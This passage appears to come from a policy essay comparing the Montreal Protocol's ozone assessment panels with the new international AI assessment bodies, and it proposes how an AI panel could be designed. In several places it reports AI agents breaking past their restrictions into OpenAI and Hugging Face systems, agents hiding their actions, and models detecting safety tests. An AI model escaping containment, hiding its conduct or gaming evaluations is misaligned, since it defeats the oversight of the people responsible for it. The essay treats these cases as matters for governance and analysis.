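People who defend the panels often reply that ozone looks easy only in hindsight. Scientists first warned about CFCs in 1974, and governments spent most of the next decade unable to agree on international controls. The Vienna Convention of 1985, the framework agreement for protecting the ozone layer, did not require countries to cut CFCs.

Benedick gives several reasons why nobody could have counted on success. The European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union made two thirds of the world's CFCs and opposed strong limits. Industry warned that restrictions would put nearly $400 billion of equipment and hundreds of thousands of jobs at risk. In 1987 there was still no replacement for CFCs in nearly all their uses. An Indian diplomat told Benedick dismissively that ozone depletion was a "rich man's problem – rich man's solution".

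This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the Montreal Protocol was inevitable. It is a much weaker argument for the panels, because the deadlock ended before they existed. The 1985 assessment, the discovery of the ozone hole and American industry's decision to support international controls all helped to end it. A problem can also be difficult for ten years and then become easier. There was no replacement on the market in 1987 partly because companies had stopped looking for one, and some firms soon found cleaning methods that were cheaper than CFCs.

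The panels may have helped lower the cost of protecting the ozone layer. If TEAP's engineers found cheaper substitutes while writing their reports, the low cost was partly a result of the panels' design. Sunstein's estimates predate TEAP's work, so they don't include this effect, but they do suggest that the US expected the original cuts to be cheap even without TEAP's help.

The other reply is that panels under the ozone treaty differed in influence, as TEAP and the effects panel did, so the ease of the problem can't explain everything. The difference must come from something about the panels, although the question each panel had to answer could matter as much as how it worked.

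The trouble over methyl bromide supports the opposite view, and so do TEAP's later difficulties. The 2007 committee found that companies' interests had gradually moved away from the questions governments still needed answered, which made it harder to recruit enough experts. It also found that TEAP's long success had provoked a backlash from people who wanted more political control over it. This fits Parson's view that such panels work only while industry has something to gain.

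### Who wrote the history

Many of the people who judged the ozone panels had helped run them or negotiate the treaty. The National Research Council names them as contributors to the 2007 study.

| Person | Part in the ozone story | Part in the 2007 study |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Benedick | Led the US negotiators | Committee member |
| Mack McFarland | Scientist at DuPont, the CFC producer | Committee member |
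| Robert Watson | Co-chaired the science panel | Advised the committee |
| Stephen Andersen | Co-chaired TEAP | Advised the committee |
| Sherwood Rowland | Helped discover the threat from CFCs | Chaired the academies' board on atmospheric science |

Edward Parson was also on the committee. The committee cited two of its own members, Benedick and Parson, for its claim that the 1985 assessment broke the deadlock. William Clark, who had worked on both the Social Learning Group's study and the Harvard project, advised the committee and reviewed its draft. Andersen was one of TEAP's three leaders on the 2005 joint report. In 2007 Andersen and McFarland helped write a widely cited paper on how much the Montreal Protocol had done for the climate. The paper strengthened the case that year for faster HCFC cuts.

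None of this makes their conclusions wrong. These people knew the process very well, and the committee was candid about the effects panel and TEAP's later troubles. The committee also included members from outside ozone work, and one of its reviewers was a scientist from ExxonMobil. But Parson, Benedick and the 2007 study, which all praise TEAP, are closer to one source than to three independent ones. Gareau and Grundmann, who studied the subject as sociologists, gave more weight to profit and political leadership.

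### How much design could explain

Governments accepted binding limits on CFCs before the panels existed, and the US had strong reasons of its own, so the panels' design explains little about that decision. The design probably explains more about how quickly the controls spread to other chemicals and how closely the deadlines followed what industry could manage. The treaty itself is a large part of why reports led so directly to decisions.

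If the IPCC had adopted TEAP's membership and procedures in 1990, it would probably have closed only a small part of the gap. The change might have brought earlier action on industrial gases and better advice for a few industries. It would not have given the climate convention the power to set dates for closing coal plants, or made the US willing to accept such dates.

Nobody can turn that guess into a percentage, partly because the causes reinforced one another. The treaty gave companies a reason to help TEAP, and TEAP's findings helped the parties make the treaty stricter.

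Having only two cases is an even bigger obstacle. Ozone differed from climate in having fewer producers, lower costs, American support, a treaty with schedules for named chemicals, narrower questions and more engineers on its technology panel. With only two cases, each of these differences fits the outcome as well as the others.

The most informative missing case would be a TEAP-style panel for a large, difficult industry such as steel or cement, reporting to governments that could set binding standards. If the panel helped them agree on costly changes, its design would deserve much more credit. If they ignored good advice because the changes were expensive, the easier-problem explanation would look stronger.

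## The first international AI assessments against the same three tests

The two international assessments of AI can't provide that missing case, because neither reports to governments that can jointly set binding standards. They are more like the IPCC, which also informs governments about a very wide subject without telling them what to do. But they publish about once a year and can respond to an event within months. The first full report appeared only in January 2025, so it is too early to tell whether either body has changed a government's decision.

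### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 wanted a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI, or AI that can perform many kinds of task. According to the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety*, Britain commissioned Bengio to chair the work, and an interim version came out in May 2024. In 2025, 96 experts contributed to the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and admitted that they still disagreed on questions "minor and major".

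The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared on 3 February 2026. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a summary by a British research institute. The second edition reported that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Safety testing had also become less reliable, because models more often detected when they were being tested.

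Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN nominated members of an advisory panel, which gives only technical feedback on the draft. The writers decide which comments to accept, and the chair has ultimate responsibility for the text. A government's nominee can argue against a passage, but the government has no vote on it. Nominees also agree to promote the findings at home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership notice.

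### The UN AI Panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025) created a panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. They write a yearly report and present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN meeting where governments, companies and campaigners discuss AI. They also write shorter thematic briefs when they think it necessary. Military uses of AI are outside their remit.

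More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 places, according to the UN AI Panel's *FAQ*. The General Assembly held a recorded vote on the Secretary-General's proposed list on 12 February 2026, at the insistence of the United States. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN meeting record, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, citing reported links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

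In March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). It covers seven domains, from AI science to child safety, in fewer than 50 pages, excluding references. The members found that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. They also warned that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

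The first thematic brief followed on 21 September. It examined an incident from that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got past their restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The immediate lesson, according to the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), is that basic cybersecurity was neglected. The Panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

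### The IPCC's formula on a faster timetable

Both bodies have adopted the IPCC's rule of informing policy without prescribing it. They differ from the IPCC in how much control governments have and in how quickly they work.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on advice | No specific policy recommendations | "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" | Neutral with respect to policy |
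| Who controls the text? | The writers, under the chair | The 40 members, by "broad consensus" | Scientists, but governments approve the summary |
| Time between main reports | About a year | One year | Five to seven years |
| Shorter reports | Updates between editions | Thematic briefs | Special reports, which usually take years |

The first short update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) appeared in October 2025, nine months after the full edition.

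Assessments need this speed because AI is changing quickly. The UN AI Panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, a figure in a yearly report would be too low by a factor of three to eight when the next edition appeared. Over a six-year cycle, task length would grow more than a thousandfold even at the slower rate.

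Keeping to the rule has already proved difficult. The page for the September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, describes practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as possible options, not recommendations. Two days after the brief came out, Bengio addressed the UN Security Council as the Panel's co-chair. He called for a shared system for reporting AI incidents and for international agreements, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026) reports that he also called for licensing of the most advanced AI.

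A member may voice personal opinions, as Robert Watson did when he told governments in Helsinki in 1989 that strict limits on two solvents would be necessary. But delegates might not separate a co-chair's views from the Panel's. The written reports can also come close to recommending policy. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, a critical article in Tech Policy Press, describes a UN-supported global AI fund as the Panel's "proposed response" to the concentration of AI.

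### Who needs these reports, and for what

The parties to the ozone treaty ask their panels specific questions and then make decisions. Neither AI body has a client that does this. The Bletchley governments wanted evidence for "critical decisions" about AI but did not specify which ones. The General Assembly gave its panel an even broader subject, the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and let it choose the topics of its briefs. A minister deciding whether schools may use a particular chatbot needs a much narrower answer than either report is designed to give.

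Governments had only five days to read the preliminary report before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. The report is far shorter than an IPCC volume, but officials in small ministries would still have had little time to discuss it with colleagues.

The September brief was arguably more salient. It came out within about two months of the single event it covered, and two days before the Security Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. But no government body had formally requested it, so the Panel had to guess what governments would want to read about, and it guessed correctly. TEAP usually doesn't have to guess, because the parties tell it what they want.

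Governments also want different things from an assessment. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel, China's representative wanted it to treat capacity-building, or help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI, as a "core issue". The second International AI Safety Report instead concentrated on risks from the most capable systems and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition had covered. Bengio explained that a narrower report would complement the UN's. The change probably made the report more useful to governments preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks but less useful to those worried mainly about discrimination by systems already in use.

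### Whether the findings look sound

The International AI Safety Report goes through two rounds of review. Outside specialists read early drafts. The advisory panel then comments on a combined draft, as do a group of senior researchers, civil society groups and industry. The industry reviewers of the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies have evidence that outsiders need, but they also have an interest in how the report describes their products. Letting them comment but not decide what the report says seems a reasonable compromise, although readers have to trust the writers to resist bad arguments from well-informed companies.

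Four of the UN AI Panel's 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company, according to Tony Oweke in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, doubts that the Panel can be fully protected from the industry's influence.

Resolution 79/325 requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, found no declarations of individual members' interests. The report named its donors, which were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence of capture. (Dignum had served on the UN advisory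 body that recommended creating the Panel.)

The criticism grew sharper in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

Industry ties don't have to ruin an expert panel. They didn't ruin TEAP, but TEAP balanced rival interests against each other and can exclude a member with a conflict of interest from a topic. The UN AI Panel's first brief was critical of OpenAI, which helps answer the suspicion that the Panel protects companies. But a donor could also influence which risks get attention, and criticism of one company wouldn't reveal that.

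Tucker and colleagues also noticed that the preliminary report warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems, yet relies heavily on them for its claims about what AI can do. This is hard to avoid while companies control access to the best models. For the September brief, the Panel used an independent investigation by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, as well as companies' disclosures.

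According to Oweke, thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The Panel released its September brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised updates. Even six weeks of expert review, the IPCC's minimum, would have delayed it until November, long after the Security Council met. Publishing early was probably the right choice for a brief about one well-documented incident. It would be riskier for a disputed scientific question, where a correction might reach far fewer people than the original claim.

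### Whether the process looks fair

The UN AI Panel is far more representative than the IPCC's author teams. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, eight of them in Africa, and more than half the members are from Africa, Asia, Latin America or the Caribbean. The advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report includes nominees from Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, but nearly all the report's writers work at institutions in Europe or North America.

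The UN AI Panel's weakness is its rules. Oweke explains that governments adopted a vague resolution because they could not agree on detailed operating principles. Developing countries wanted a limited way for governments to guide the Panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any way for governments to influence the science. A meeting of all member states sets the rules for the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, but nobody specified who should write the UN AI Panel's rules.

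After the February vote, Britain's representative urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they decided. In July, Tucker and colleagues still couldn't tell how the Panel settles disputes or chooses its priorities. The Panel describes its mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreement, but its report presents a "broad consensus", with a note that no member has to endorse every point. The members had been working together for only four months, though, and waiting for full rules would have meant missing the Geneva meeting. Having no government-written rules also protects them from the pressure that IPCC authors face, but a delegate who suspects bias has no procedure to check the report against.

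Governments also disagreed about who should run the secretariat. Oweke writes that they were unwilling to let the UN's digital technology office run it and wanted to involve many UN agencies. The head of that office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other agencies, but the UN can't review or approve the findings.

The British government has a larger role in the International AI Safety Report. It commissioned the series and published its principles and procedures. The secretariat is in Britain's AI Security Institute, according to a release from the report's Office of the Chair. This could make the series look less neutral to a government that distrusts Britain, even though it doesn't give Britain control over the text.

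The most serious objection comes from the United States, whose representative in February called the UN AI Panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United States is also not listed among the countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 International AI Safety Report. China takes part in both assessments. Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the Panel's members, according to an Associated Press story carried by LexisNexis (2026).

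American opposition matters more than a single vote out of 193. The preliminary report estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. On ozone, by contrast, the United States led the campaign for controls. The AI assessments still have American expertise, since two Americans serve on the UN AI Panel and many of the International AI Safety Report's writers work at American universities. But as with the IPCC, the US government can more easily ignore findings from a process it never supported.

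The American objection also shows a limit of the three tests. It was about whether the UN should deal with AI at all, and publishing conflict declarations or adding reviewers wouldn't answer it.

### Who is responsible when AI causes harm

Two other criticisms concern the Panel's language. The first is that its definition of AI leaves out the people who build it. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compared it with earlier official definitions:

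- The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy.
- Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases.
- The EU's AI Act of 2024 restored the idea that somebody designs the autonomy.
- The UN AI Panel describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or designers.

Salvaggio argues that governments that adopt this wording may ask what a system did and forget to ask who decided to build and release it. He links the wording to Bengio's concern with AI that behaves in ways its designers didn't expect.

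The Panel can defend its definition fairly well. It is a loose description in an introduction, qualified by "broadly speaking", and it doesn't replace any legal definition. The OECD had dropped the reference to human-defined objectives from its own definition three years earlier. Salvaggio also quotes a finding from the same report that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm. His point would be stronger if a government copied the Panel's definition into a statute, because courts would then have to decide what it covers.

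In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) made a related complaint about the September brief. They argued that OpenAI's agents did what one would expect of systems with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak controls. They saw the incident as an ordinary failure of security and oversight, and existing corporate liability law as a sufficient basis for action. They thought the brief directed attention to the model instead, partly through words such as "willingly" that suggest a human mind.

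The brief does state that such words are shorthand for observable behaviour, which it attributes to "deliberate corporate choices". It also discusses liability and the difficulty of proving what caused a loss and deciding what counts as reasonable care. The two explanations are compatible, because a company can be responsible for poor safeguards and its training methods can also produce agents that look for ways around better ones. But they point to different remedies, so a panel that is supposed to avoid prescribing policy has reason to give both similar weight.

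### What governments have done so far

More than 3,000 people attended the Geneva dialogue on 6 and 7 July, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN AI Panel presented its findings, and the co-chairs later published a summary of the discussion. Governments had no decision to make on the panel's report because the Dialogue can't regulate or enforce anything. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the meeting as "informed by" the report, which is probably the strongest claim anyone can make about the report's influence there.

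The recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary included unequal access to AI, capacity-building, human rights and the protection of children, all of which appear in the preliminary report. But the General Assembly had put the first three on the Dialogue's agenda in 2025, before the Panel had any members. Child protection wasn't on that agenda, so it is slightly better evidence of the report's influence, though governments had many other reasons to raise it.

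In September, AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Much of that increase must come from the spread of AI and a series of widely reported incidents. At the Security Council, Bengio's request for shared incident reporting closely resembled one from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at the same meeting. If governments create such a system, it will be hard to tell whose advice they followed.

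The governments at that meeting disagreed sharply about who should govern AI. The American representative warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". France's foreign minister wanted common rules within the UN, while Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. A better account of the Hugging Face incident would be unlikely to settle these disagreements.

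Official responses to the International AI Safety Report have also been modest. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records that Bengio discussed the 2026 edition with Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, and others at a summit in India in February 2026. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page updated in June 2026, summarises the findings and names the country's adviser. The first edition is among the resources for a brief on AI deception by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, available on the UN University's website. These examples show that officials know about the series, but none is a law or a policy decision.

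The International AI Safety Report's influence is clearest in the UN AI Panel's work. Both the February and July reports describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for good evidence may act too late. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN AI Panel, and two other panel members had been senior advisers to the Safety Report. These people probably brought the idea with them. Because some of the same people worked on both, agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate groups would be.

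This record is too short to judge either body's influence. The UN AI Panel's members took up their posts only in February 2026 and haven't yet written a full report. The ozone panels' first reports were followed a year later by a treaty meeting with control schedules on its agenda. The nearest equivalents for the UN AI Panel are the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and a later General Assembly review, where governments may decide whether to continue the Panel's mandate.

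## Design features for an international AI assessment body

Governments could use some of the ozone panels' working methods for AI without a treaty. They could send written questions to small technical committees and receive a list of options, with costs, within months. The panels' most important feature was probably their group of engineers from competing companies, who all had a reason to solve the problem. That would be harder to reproduce for AI, because most AI rules so far require things that companies can do alone.

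### Formal requests from a body that can act

The parties to the Montreal Protocol often asked TEAP a question before making a decision. In 1990 they asked for the earliest feasible date for ending methyl chloroform use, and two years later they brought the deadline forward by nine years. By contrast, the biodiversity convention's governments never formally authorised the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the National Research Council suggests was the assessment's most serious flaw.

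These cases are only suggestive, because governments tend to ask how to do something when they already want to do it. A request may reflect their willingness to act without increasing it. The ozone panel on environmental effects also had little visible influence despite its formal mandate, and the parties did little with the HFC-23 update they had requested.

Requesting reports was useful to the ozone parties because the parties could change a chemical's schedule at their next meeting. No international body has a comparable power over AI. The UN General Assembly's resolution gives governments no way to request a report from the UN AI Panel, which writes briefs "as it deems necessary". But nothing in the resolution stops the Panel from accepting a question, and doing so might spare it some criticism. Tucker and colleagues asked why the Panel chose to examine the incident at OpenAI and Hugging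 Face first. The Panel would not have had to defend that choice if a group of governments had asked for the brief.

Governments could also use requests to keep the experts busy with harmless questions, and few would ask about their own failures. An AI body would therefore need the ozone panels' freedom to raise problems that nobody has asked about.

### Reports that set out options

The 1989 ozone synthesis showed delegates that controlling two neglected solvents would lower chlorine in 2050 by more than phasing out CFCs would. Both solvents had control schedules within a year. This is decent evidence that a clear list of options can help. However, governments had still not acted on the option of ending the quarantine use of methyl bromide twelve years after the science panel calculated its benefit.

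The panels could make the solvent comparison because they could express every chemical's effect in the same unit, parts per billion of chlorine. This let delegates compare very different policy measures at a glance. AI risks have no such unit. Researchers at MIT keep a catalogue of more than 1,600 of them, and there is no sensible way to add them up. For example, fewer harmful chatbot conversations with children wouldn't make up for more break-ins by AI agents.

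The obvious candidates for a single number all have problems. Computing power is fairly easy to count, but it indicates how capable a system might be, which is only loosely related to how much harm it will do. The number of reported incidents depends on who reports them. Measuring chlorine doesn't change how much of it there is, but a safety test score can improve because a developer trained the model for that test or because the model detects that it is being tested.

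Experts can still compare options on a narrow question, where a makeshift measure is enough. For break-ins by AI agents, they could count how many past cases each safeguard would have stopped. The UN AI Panel has started by reviewing approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity. One of its members, Qinghua Lu, cautioned in the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that such practices may not be enough as agents become more capable. A regulator would also need to know which version of each practice to require, what it would cost and how much it would help.

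Some people will see any list of options as a disguised recommendation, because the experts decide what goes on it. A formal request for options makes this less of a problem. The National Research Council holds that assessors should recommend policies only when someone with authority has clearly asked them to, and a government that has asked for costed options has little reason to object to them.

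### Small committees for single subjects

Reviewers have praised TEAP's committees more than any other part of the ozone system, though several of those reviewers had worked on ozone themselves. The methyl bromide committee struggled despite having the same basic structure as the others, so a small expert group isn't enough by itself.

Dividing the work by industry suited ozone because companies used CFCs in separate products, so foam makers could find a substitute without waiting for refrigerator makers. General-purpose AI doesn't divide by industry, since the same model may help a pupil with an essay and search a hospital's records, and a flaw in its training can affect both. Dividing the work by safety task may suit AI better. One committee could study how to contain agents during tests, another how to check whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and another how companies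 should report incidents.

The UN AI Panel could try this now, because its mandate allows it to set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. An earlier plan for the Panel, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), suggested four working groups of 15 to 20 experts on broader subjects: capabilities and risks, impacts, access, and sustainable development. The impacts group alone would have had to cover jobs, privacy and AI's effect on the climate. Groups that broad would probably write something like an IPCC chapter.

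Narrow committees can miss conflicts between their subjects. The containment committee might propose cutting test systems off from the internet, which would stop the biological weapons committee's tests from working. A main panel could point out such conflicts in comments on the committees' reports, as TEAP does.

### Industry experts with opposed interests

Using industry experts to assess technical options has the strongest ozone evidence of all the features, but it fits AI worst. The technology panel's engineers found that far larger CFC cuts were feasible than the 1979 studies had. Members of the methyl bromide committee, however, fought each other, and producers of methyl bromide had nothing to gain from alternatives.

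Containing AI agents during tests is the kind of hard but narrow problem that Parson thought suited such groups. OpenAI failed at it in the summer of 2026 despite its resources. The UN AI Panel points out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every new pattern.

Members who can check each other's claims but want different things are harder to find. Like the first ozone technology panel, an AI committee could start without the producers. It could recruit from cloud providers, banks, insurers and hospitals, which would suffer if an AI agent escaped control and so have good reason to question a developer who calls a safeguard too expensive. But a bank knows little about how a developer trained the model it uses, whereas an electronics firm knew exactly how it cleaned its own circuit boards. The committee would soon need the developers, who are rivals but share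 an interest in rules that cost little to follow. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, warns that developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems.

Morse and colleagues would keep anyone with current ties to industry off the main expert committee and allow up to three such people in each working group. That would make the report more credible to outsiders, but it might leave too few people with industry ties to catch each other's exaggerations.

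Companies also need a reason to take part. TEAP's members took part mainly to get help with current or expected rules. The table summarises the main AI rules. Its sources are The Paypers (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) for the American states, and The Next Web (2026) for the EU's powers.

| Law | What it requires of large developers | Would a company need its rivals' help? |
|---|---|---|
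| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Possibly, because the law leaves open how much is enough |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 15 days | Rarely |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Rarely |
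| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Have independent audits every year from 2028 | Perhaps, because auditors will want a common standard |

A company that cleaned electronics with CFCs in 1988 faced losing about half its supply and often didn't know how it would cope. An AI developer in California has to write down its safety practices and report when something goes wrong, which it can do without consulting anyone. The European law gives companies more reason to cooperate because it requires results. Expected rules can matter too. In Issues in Science and Technology, Parson argued that even modest controls get managers' attention if stricter ones seem likely, and that some firms take part hoping to prevent a rule altogether.

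The few rival companies with secret models almost certainly won't share how they train their best ones, because Parson's approach fails when one company could gain a decisive advantage. They might share how they contain agents during tests, because few customers choose a model for the quality of its maker's test environment. Some of the benefit of better containment would also go to the company itself, since the agents broke into OpenAI's own systems too. Parson thought such "no regrets" measures were a good place to begin.

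He also saw a possible advantage in industries with few producers. A company that adopts an expensive safeguard alone may lose business to its competitors, but not if they all adopt it together. An expert group could help them coordinate if it had the same protection from competition law as TEAP's groups. For AI, that coordination would have to include Chinese developers, which don't answer to the same regulators as American ones.

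At the Security Council in September, Sam Altman called for secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to share new vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua. That is encouraging, but a company gives up little by saying it. The call would be more convincing if OpenAI and its competitors each lent a committee some of their best security engineers for several weeks a year.

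### Expert control of the text

The ozone record is only weak evidence that an assessment body should keep governments from editing or approving its text. Governments rewrote the 1989 synthesis and approved the summary of the 2005 joint report with the IPCC, and stronger controls followed in both cases. Leaving the text to experts does protect specific findings, which governments have sometimes removed from IPCC summaries.

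Both international AI bodies already have this control. But governments have much less contact with the UN AI Panel than the ozone parties have with TEAP. In his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke warns that scientists completely isolated from governments may produce findings policymakers can't use. One modest remedy would be to invite governments to publish written replies to each report, without letting them change it.

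### Short reports between full ones

TEAP's short reports fed directly into the parties' yearly meetings, which is fairly good evidence for using such reports. They worked because the questions were narrow and the committees had already studied the subject for years. Short reports are even more necessary for AI because it changes so quickly, and both AI bodies already publish them.

Fast reporting risks leaving too little time for checking. Morse and colleagues suggested that working groups report every six months and publish extra reports when needed, first as drafts and then in final form after the main committee had looked at them. Many readers would probably see only the draft. The methyl bromide procedure is better here because the government concerned can respond before the committee issues its final version. An AI committee could give the companies and governments named in a report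 the same chance to reply.

### A treaty and a shared goal

The parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed to cut certain chemicals, so they could ask TEAP how to do it. Governments haven't agreed on a comparable goal for AI. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) examined what delegations said at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to be grounded in international human rights law. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, didn't mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Access to AI was the one theme that kept coming up.

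Access might therefore be a better first subject than safety for a UN report that sets out policy options. Governments could ask, for example, what it would cost to give universities in ten African countries enough computing power to test AI models in local languages. An expert committee can answer that without first settling what AI governance is for.

A treaty body with the power to act on such answers seems a long way off. According to the Inquirer, when the General Assembly appointed the Panel, the American representative said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested at the Security Council that countries begin with narrow agreements everyone can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A panel serving such an agreement would at least know what the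 participating countries wanted to achieve.

### Who could ask in the meantime

The General Assembly can already question the Panel's co-chairs at up to two sessions a year, but a spoken answer cannot replace several months of work by a technical committee. The Assembly could add a procedure for written requests when it reviews the Panel's mandate in September 2027.

An earlier opportunity comes with the second Dialogue on 3 and 4 May. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must lead talks among governments on "common understandings on priority areas" (Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). The co-chairs could ask the Panel for a short options paper on one of those areas, although even a good paper would lead only to a non-binding text.

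Regulators are the closest thing AI has to the parties to the ozone treaty, because they can act on what they learn. The European Commission and a few other governments that are writing AI rules could jointly put a question to an expert committee. Parson thought an ozone-style process could help with climate change even if the United States stayed out, because American companies operating abroad would face other countries' rules. The same could be true of American AI companies that sell in Europe. But if only rich countries asked the questions, others would have good reason to doubt that the committee had considered their interests. Inviting regulators from countries such as Brazil, India and Kenya to help write the request would make the request fairer, though it would probably take longer.

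### Competing proposals

People debated the design of an AI panel before the UN created one. In 2023 the Carnegie Endowment published a proposal for an AI safety panel modelled on the IPCC, and in 2024 the UN's advisory body recommended a scientific panel. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) summarises another 2024 paper, in which Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues called for involving policymakers and reporting on benefits as well as risks, so that more countries would take part. The UN chose a panel of individual experts that covers both benefits and risks but gives governments no say over the text.

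The case for one independent panel is that governments are more likely to trust scientists who don't also make the rules. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, cite the UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation, set up in 1955. Its experts, nominated by 31 countries, assess the evidence and leave standards to other organisations, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Velasco and colleagues credit this separation with preserving trust through periods of political tension. The UN AI Panel, however, has no equivalent standard-setting agency to which it can pass its findings.

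The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls worldwide technical consensus a "necessary prerequisite" for any global commitment on AI harms. That is too strong, since governments agreed to cut CFCs in 1987 while scientists were still arguing about the cause of the ozone hole. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) would have the research community around NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, build consensus using the IPCC's open nominations and plain summaries. Researchers could start quickly without waiting for diplomats, but no government would have to read the result.

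In the main recent proposal for government approval, Morse and colleagues suggested that a council of 40 countries, elected by the General Assembly, approve the experts and the yearly report. They argued that governments would take a report more seriously if they had endorsed it. To avoid the IPCC's long fights over wording, the experts' text would stand unless two thirds of the council voted to change it, and any country could record its disagreement in a footnote.

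On a council of 40, changing a sentence would take 27 votes, which protects the experts' wording well. But approving the whole report would also take 27, so 14 countries could block it until the experts softened a passage. That is still much better than the IPCC's approval sessions, where a single government can cause long delays.

The remaining design puts a technical-options panel beside the science panel. Its nearest model is Parson's 2002 climate plan, in which small expert groups would advise an official body but publish their own reports, and a separate process would pick subjects that were ready for such work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* proposes a neutral centre where companies share information about risks, which could support this design for AI.

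This division would let the UN AI Panel go on describing what AI can do and what might go wrong, with a membership that reflects the whole world. The technical groups could work for whichever regulators had a question, and could include company engineers without exposing the main panel to more accusations of industry influence. The drawback is that another set of AI bodies would compete for the same experts. The groups would also depend on regulators whose rules are strict enough to make companies want to help.

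### An illustration: how to test AI agents safely
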